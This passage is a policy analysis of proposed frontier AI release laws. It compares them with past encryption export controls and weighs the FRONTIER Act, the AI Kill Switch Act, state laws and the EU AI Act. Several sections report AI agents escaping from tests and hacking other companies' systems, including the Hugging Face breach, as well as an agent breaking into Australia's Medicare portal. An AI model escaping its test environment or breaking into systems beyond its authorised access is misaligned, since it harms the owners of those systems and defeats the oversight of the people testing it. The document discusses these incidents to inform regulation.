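A 30-day review was less of a burden on a company in 2000 than it is now, because the company could sell its product in the United States while officials read the paperwork. After October 2000, it could also sell to close allies during the review. In 2026, a review before release delayed access for American customers too, and allies sometimes waited even longer, as with Mythos 5.1.

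Lutnick's first letter, in June, was also stricter about foreign employees. Both earlier rules made it fairly easy for American companies to share controlled technology with their foreign employees in the United States, but the letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models.

Clinton's 1996 order stated that encryption exports could harm the country even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing secrets. Foreign supply still mattered, as the quick response to Europe showed. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, similarly argues that the ban on Fable 5 was hard to sustain while other models had comparable abilities. That may have put pressure on officials, but Anthropic had also just trained a new filter, so the timing alone doesn't show that competition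 ended the ban.

Foreign models are also less complete substitutes than foreign encryption was. A programmer anywhere could use a published encryption method and get encryption as strong as an American product's. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged in May 2026 that one leading Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier, and found in July that another was comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Controlling the best American models could therefore keep some abilities out of reach for a few months, whereas controlling encryption achieved very little by the late 1990s.

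Controls can also push customers towards foreign suppliers. In the late 1990s Europeans learned about ECHELON, a US-led eavesdropping network, and became less willing to follow American encryption policy. At the G7 summit in June 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. Chinese models already handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, although its users aren't typical of the market.

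Security researchers complained in both 2015 and 2026 that controls aimed at attackers would stop defenders from finding and fixing flaws. The 2021 rule addressed this by basing restrictions on what the customer would do with the tool and whether the system's owner had agreed. Lutnick's first letter had no comparable exception. A test based on purpose might work better for a hosted model than for software sold to a customer, because the model's developer can watch an account for signs of an attack, while the software's seller may never hear from the customer again. Users could still lie about which systems they were allowed to test.

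A review of AI models could spread to other fields more easily than the encryption review did. BIS could apply the encryption rules to hacking tools only if the tools contained encryption, whereas a general-purpose model has all its abilities in one product.

### Where the comparison fails

Encryption mainly protects its users. The NSA feared losing its ability to read foreign communications, whereas a frontier model could help someone break into a hospital's computers or make a weapon. The United States could live with freely available encryption, but that is weak evidence that it could safely drop controls on models. Intrusion software is a better comparison on this point because people can use it directly against others.

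Encryption products were also technically easier to review than AI models are. Engineers had designed the product to do a particular thing and could describe it in a letter. They could lengthen the keys of an approved product without another review if they certified that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Nobody can list all of a new model's abilities from its design, so testers have to look for them. A model may also become more dangerous when a user connects it to better tools.

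The biggest difference is that a developer can withdraw or change a hosted model after release. Once a company had shipped an encryption program, officials could block further sales but could not change the copies already abroad. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide in an evening and brought it back with a new filter.

Because a hosted model can be withdrawn after release, a mistake is easier to correct, though not completely, and the case for a long wait before release is weaker. The ability to withdraw a model also gives the government power over it for as long as it is on sale. A foreign bank that bought an American encryption program in 2000 could keep using its copy whatever officials later decided, but a bank that built its systems on Fable 5 had no copy of the model to keep using.

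Open-weight models are much more like exported programs because developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Officials in both periods exempted freely published work from review, although it was the hardest to take back. In 2000, however, they at least asked programmers to send a copy or a web address when they posted code. The August framework has no known equivalent for open-weight models, even though such a notice would not delay anyone.

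## What would a law on model releases need to contain?

A law on model releases would need to specify which models or companies it covers, who can hold a model back, on what grounds and for how long, and how the developer can challenge the decision. The United States has no such federal law. Two bills in Congress would let officials stop a dangerous model, but neither would require developers to get permission before every release. A sensible law would probably cover the largest developers, require tests of their models for particular dangers, and allow short holds that a court can review quickly.

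### The main texts

The more detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it was still with two House committees by early September, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Every developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish a report on each new model of that size by the day of its release. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those that have spent more than $10 billion would have to hire a government-licensed assessor to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Both upper tiers also have a revenue test. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model by emergency order.

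The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, came out the same day. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or a milder step after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

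Democrats will control both chambers after that. Politico reported that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has outlined a six-principle framework for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms from AI, according to a notice published with the committee's *Cantwell Statement on Reinstatement of Jensen Huang*.

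Three states already have laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explains that all three require developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports and to tell officials about serious incidents, and that Illinois also requires independent audits. None of these laws lets a state hold back a model's release. New York's legislature passed a version in 2025 that banned releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

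The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, demanding the source code if necessary, and make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 10 November Australia announced a plan for compulsory rules, but the government has not yet published a draft law, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman.

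| Choice | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | State laws | EU AI Act | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee | In committee | Enacted | In force | Announced |
| Coverage | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; extra duties for big spenders | Hosted systems with over $100 million of training compute and at least $500 million of yearly revenue | Frontier models, with most duties on large developers | General-purpose models; stricter duties from 10<sup>25</sup> operations or by designation | "Frontier AI" companies, not yet defined |
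| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director | Nobody | European Commission | Not announced |
| Grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident, such as loss of control | None | Breach of duties or serious systemic risk | Not announced |
| Length of hold | Up to 45 days, then 90, renewable | No limit stated | None | No limit stated | Not announced |
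| What becomes public | Final orders; developers' frameworks, model reports and audits | Voluntary shutdown standards | Developers' frameworks and model reports | List of models with systemic risk | Developers' frameworks |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal court in Washington | Reconsideration; D.C. Circuit | No hold to appeal | EU courts | Not announced |
| One body or several | Commerce, with optional expert panels | Homeland Security | State authorities | Commission, with a scientific panel | New regulator, with the AI Safety Institute |

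### Permission for every release, or a power to stop a few?

Days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. The economic case for such a power is strong, because a developer that delays a dangerous model loses sales to competitors, while most of the people whom a cyberattack or an epidemic would hurt are not its customers.

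OpenAI prefers a weaker system. Its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make CAISI the main federal body for frontier AI safety. According to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release but give CAISI no power to block the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This is consistent with OpenAI's complaint that government-controlled access, as in the GPT-5.6 preview, shouldn't become the long-term default. The complaint is convincing against a system in which officials clear customers one by one, but less so against a power that officials use rarely and have to justify in writing.

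Requiring approval for every frontier model would be expensive. If each day of delay cost society $10 million in lost work, a 30-day hold would cost $300 million (these figures are invented). To be worth the money, the review would need a 30% chance of preventing an incident that does $1 billion of damage, which is roughly the FRONTIER Act's minimum for a catastrophe. For a $100 billion disaster, a 0.3% chance would be enough. So the case for holding every model depends on rare and enormous disasters, whose probability nobody can estimate well. Officials also have a reason to delay too much, because the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed but may never notice what it lost while waiting. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration have made the same complaint for decades.

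For hosted models, a power to stop the few dangerous ones seems better than requiring approval for all of them. Open-weight models are different because an order issued after publication can't recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification that needs a new report, but the developer could post the report and the weights at the same time. A law could instead require a few weeks' notice before anyone publishes the weights of an unusually capable model, so officials have time to test it and, if necessary, order a hold on its release.

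### Delay, large companies and defenders

Some opponents of release controls fear that any delay will help China. A statutory deadline limits the delay, but the strength of the review then depends on the agency's capacity to finish on time, a problem that the Institute for Security and Technology identified in OpenAI's blueprint. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency would hold up the whole industry. More funding would help with both problems, and the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget.

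A second worry is that only large companies can afford the lawyers, auditors and staff to deal with a regulator. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by putting the most expensive duties on developers that have spent more than $10 billion. Published rules would also help small companies, which the White House mostly left out of its August briefing. But exempting small developers from testing altogether would be risky, because one of them could build a dangerous model cheaply. A better law would exempt them from paperwork but keep the regulator's power to stop a model.

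The security experts who protested in June made the third objection, that a restriction meant for attackers takes tools from the people who defend hospitals and banks. The FRONTIER Act would let officials avoid this by limiting an order to particular users, purposes or channels, or to the time when certain safeguards are missing. The Commerce Secretary could, for example, suspend the public version of a model and leave vetted defenders with access. But the bill doesn't require officials to limit orders this way, and it has no standards for choosing the defenders. The 2021 export rule on hacking tools had written exceptions for defensive work, which would be worth copying.

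### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law should apply to large AI developers, whatever the size of each model. The test could be a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing. American law already works this way in banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly and supervising the company is easier than repeatedly redefining the product. They expect the law to cover five to ten American companies.

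Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly criticize the compute threshold. In September 2024, weeks after California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Both models also did better when they had more time to think about a question, which uses computing power after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that lawyers would have to decide what counts as training, for example whether to include a failed run that the developer restarts, or learning that continues after release.

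Their argument looks stronger than it did in 2025, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could qualify as a "very large frontier developer" because of its spending and one huge training run, but the Commerce Secretary could not suspend any of its models below the threshold. The bill would also let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If dangerous models are getting smaller, officials would need the power to lower it instead. The bill's approach made sense when people expected computing to get cheaper and ordinary models to grow past 10<sup>26</sup>.

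Supervising the company would also cover risks unrelated to a release. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention sabotage by insiders and the handling of secret training methods. The OpenAI prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach is a later example, since the company never meant to sell it.

A specialised model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow systems out of their proposal, and a spending test would miss a nonprofit that builds a biological design model. The table compares three ways of deciding what a law covers.

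| Case | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations? | Developer spends over $1 billion? | Would a test of capabilities cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hacking model that a leading company trains efficiently | No | Yes | Yes |
| Research prototype that a leading company never plans to release | Possibly | Yes | Only if the law covers internal use |
| Evo 2, the open model of DNA | No | No | Only with a biological test |
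| Dangerous model from a small start-up | Probably not | No | Yes, if somebody tests it |

A law could combine company rules with reviews by capability. A company's size would decide whether it has to report, admit testers and keep models secure. Tests of hacking, biology or chemistry capabilities would then decide which of its models need stricter treatment. This would also solve a practical problem with Executive Order 14409, which lets officials measure a model privately only if its developer volunteers it. Legislators would still need a separate rule for small developers of specialised tools.

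### What standard must a model meet?

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An emergency order requires an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must therefore be present or impending, but the harm need not be. A model that could help a group build a weapon over the next two years might qualify today. This is useful for biological threats, where waiting for signs of an attack would be far too late, but it gives officials much more freedom than the word "imminent" suggests.

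The bill is also unclear about what to compare a model with. It covers help with weapons that "is not publicly available", which might exclude anything people can already get from a free open-weight model. A later clause excludes information already available in similar form, but only from sources other than AI models of this general kind. Officials could cite that clause to argue that a free Chinese model doesn't count. In a case like Fable 5, where Anthropic showed that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, the outcome might depend on which clause a judge stressed. A better law would specify what to compare a model with and include open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

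The assessors of the largest developers would apply a broader test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The test is reasonable in principle, but almost any popular product would pass if the assessor counted every small benefit to hundreds of millions of users and used a low estimate of the chance of disaster.

In a blueprint from August, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks (ARI, 2026). Bullock shows why this is necessary with the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which complied with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) likewise argues that transparency alone is not enough. It would have developers test each model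 for four listed risks, publish a summary of the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months.

A law should address the evidence behind an order as well as the standard for issuing one. The FRONTIER Act requires the Commerce Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before issuing a final order, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who publishes no methods could therefore skip the assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring Commerce to publish its methods by a deadline.

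### One agency or several?

Cantwell wants the government to lead the testing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, she names the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely mainly on private assessors licensed by the Commerce Department, and would allow expert panels on particular risks to advise on the licences.

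Private assessors can grow faster than a government agency and are less exposed to political pressure, but the companies they assess pay them. Bullock warns that under the Illinois law auditors will compete to give their customers the least trouble, and that only the uncertain threat of lawsuits will discourage companies from hiring the most lenient ones. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove that threat by making assessors immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe. It relies instead on conflict-of-interest rules and officials' power to revoke an assessor's licence. Whether that is enough depends on how closely Commerce watches the assessors. Some tests also need secret information about weapons, which favours Cantwell's approach.

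Separate agencies for hacking, biology and chemistry would have the best expertise, but a general-purpose model has abilities in all three fields. If each agency could block a release, a developer might satisfy two of them and wait months for the third. OpenAI faced a milder version of this problem in June, when Lutnick reportedly warned it not to release GPT-5.6 without the agreement of more agencies. Under a reasonable compromise, each agency would set the tests in its field, and one official would make the final decision and have to explain in writing any disagreement with the agencies.

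Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to issue an order. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that person and could ignore the advice. Licensed assessors would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also issue an order without a referral. This gives little of the protection against political favouritism that Amodei asked for alongside the power to block releases. Requiring an independent assessment to support any final order would come closer to what Amodei asked for.

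### How long can a hold last, and who can appeal?

The table shows what would have followed if both bills had been law on 12 June and the government had stopped Fable 5 that day with an order valid under each. In reality, a jailbreak by a human tester would probably not have counted as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Step | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Congress learns of the order | By 15 June | Through a report with no deadline |
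| Developer's first challenge | Hearing request by 22 June | Request for reconsideration by 14 June |
| Officials decide | By 22 July | By 19 June; silence means refusal |
| Court review | Only after a final order | Petition to the D.C. Circuit by 11 August |
| Order ends | By 27 July, or as late as 25 October if a final order follows; renewable after that | No date set |

The FRONTIER Act's time limits are its best feature. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can then issue a 90-day final order based on a written finding, and each renewal requires a new finding. At the hearing, the government has to show the developer its evidence and prove its case. These rules are far better than the June letter, which set no end date.

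The FRONTIER Act is weaker on access to a court, because it bars review of whether an order meets the statute's terms until there is a final order. The Commerce Department lifted the real controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and under the bill no court could have decided that question by then. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. A claim that the Secretary had singled out one company for its opinions does not clearly fit that exception. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days and doesn't seem to require it to wait for the department's answer, but orders under that bill have no expiry date. A good law could combine the FRONTIER Act's time limits with the AI Kill Switch Act's early access to a court.

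Courts are slow and two weeks is a long time in this industry, so the most useful protection may be the chance to fix a problem before an order takes effect. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and that chance unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for this. A developer in Anthropic's position might then have kept its model online by adding a filter, though Anthropic took 18 days to release one and officials might not have waited that long.

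### Publication and protection against favouritism

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, calls for safeguards against favouritism whichever law the government uses. He wants compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override a restriction.

The FRONTIER Act would meet some of his demands. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Provisional orders would go only to the company and Congress, so if a hold like the one in June ended early, the public would see no official document until the day it ended. The Secretary could reasonably keep the details of a dangerous flaw secret for a few weeks, but would have little reason to hide the order's existence or the model's name, since customers will notice that the model is gone.

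Giving Congress the power to override a hold on a model's release would be hard. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one chamber, and its reasoning also rules out a vote of both chambers that bypasses the president. To end a hold, Congress would therefore have to pass a law, with either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. It could get nearly the same result by making every hold expire after, for example, six months unless Congress passes a law to extend it.

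A law also has to deal with the powers that officials already have. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might apply to informal requests like the one about GPT-5.6. But it applies only when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and keep using export controls. To close this gap, Congress would have to specify how the new law and export law apply together, including to remote access.

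### Dangerous tests before release

Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers were testing models, and the texts differ on whether they cover such incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act covers them poorly because it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, which, as Broadband Breakfast pointed out, began in a test of the kind the bill excludes.

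The EU has a similar difficulty. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these incidents, according to an October report in The Next Web. The exemption, in Article 2, applies to research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. That is a good defence for the OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage, but a weaker one for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Commission could also argue that the exemption covers laboratory experiments but not an attack on another company's servers.

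The FRONTIER Act has broader coverage. An emergency order could stop a model's development or internal use. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The report would go to the Commerce Department, not to the victim. The definition of an incident includes "loss of control" without explaining it, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that this kind of vagueness can last. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still have not settled on a definition of an incident that companies must report.

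Australia proposed its plan after an AI agent got into its Medicare statistics portal. Frontier AI companies would have to secure their models during development as well as after release, allow independent evaluation and quickly notify the government of incidents. The government has also agreed to explore limits on how officials can use what a company reports, which a parliamentary committee had recommended so that companies come forward early. Such limits would be worthwhile in any law, provided they cover only prompt reports and don't excuse the incident itself.

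### What happens to state laws?

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. The bill was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The clause on audits also covers any state rule on catastrophic risk that makes a developer get "approval as a condition of" releasing a model, so the bill would prevent a state from setting up its own release review.

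Bullock thinks it would be fair to replace these state laws with strong federal rules on the same subjects, because federal agencies have far more expertise and experience in writing technical rules. But Bullock opposed the June draft, which would have blocked a much wider range of state laws for three years. Anthropic similarly argues in its framework that states should keep all their powers if Congress doesn't pass a strong law. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further.

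A federal minimum works well for transparency rules, because a developer can publish one report that satisfies the strictest state. It works much less well for release approval. If California could hold back a model that federal officials had tested and allowed, the developer would have to block access in California or delay the release for the whole country. A law could let states demand more information but let only the federal government decide whether to stop a model.
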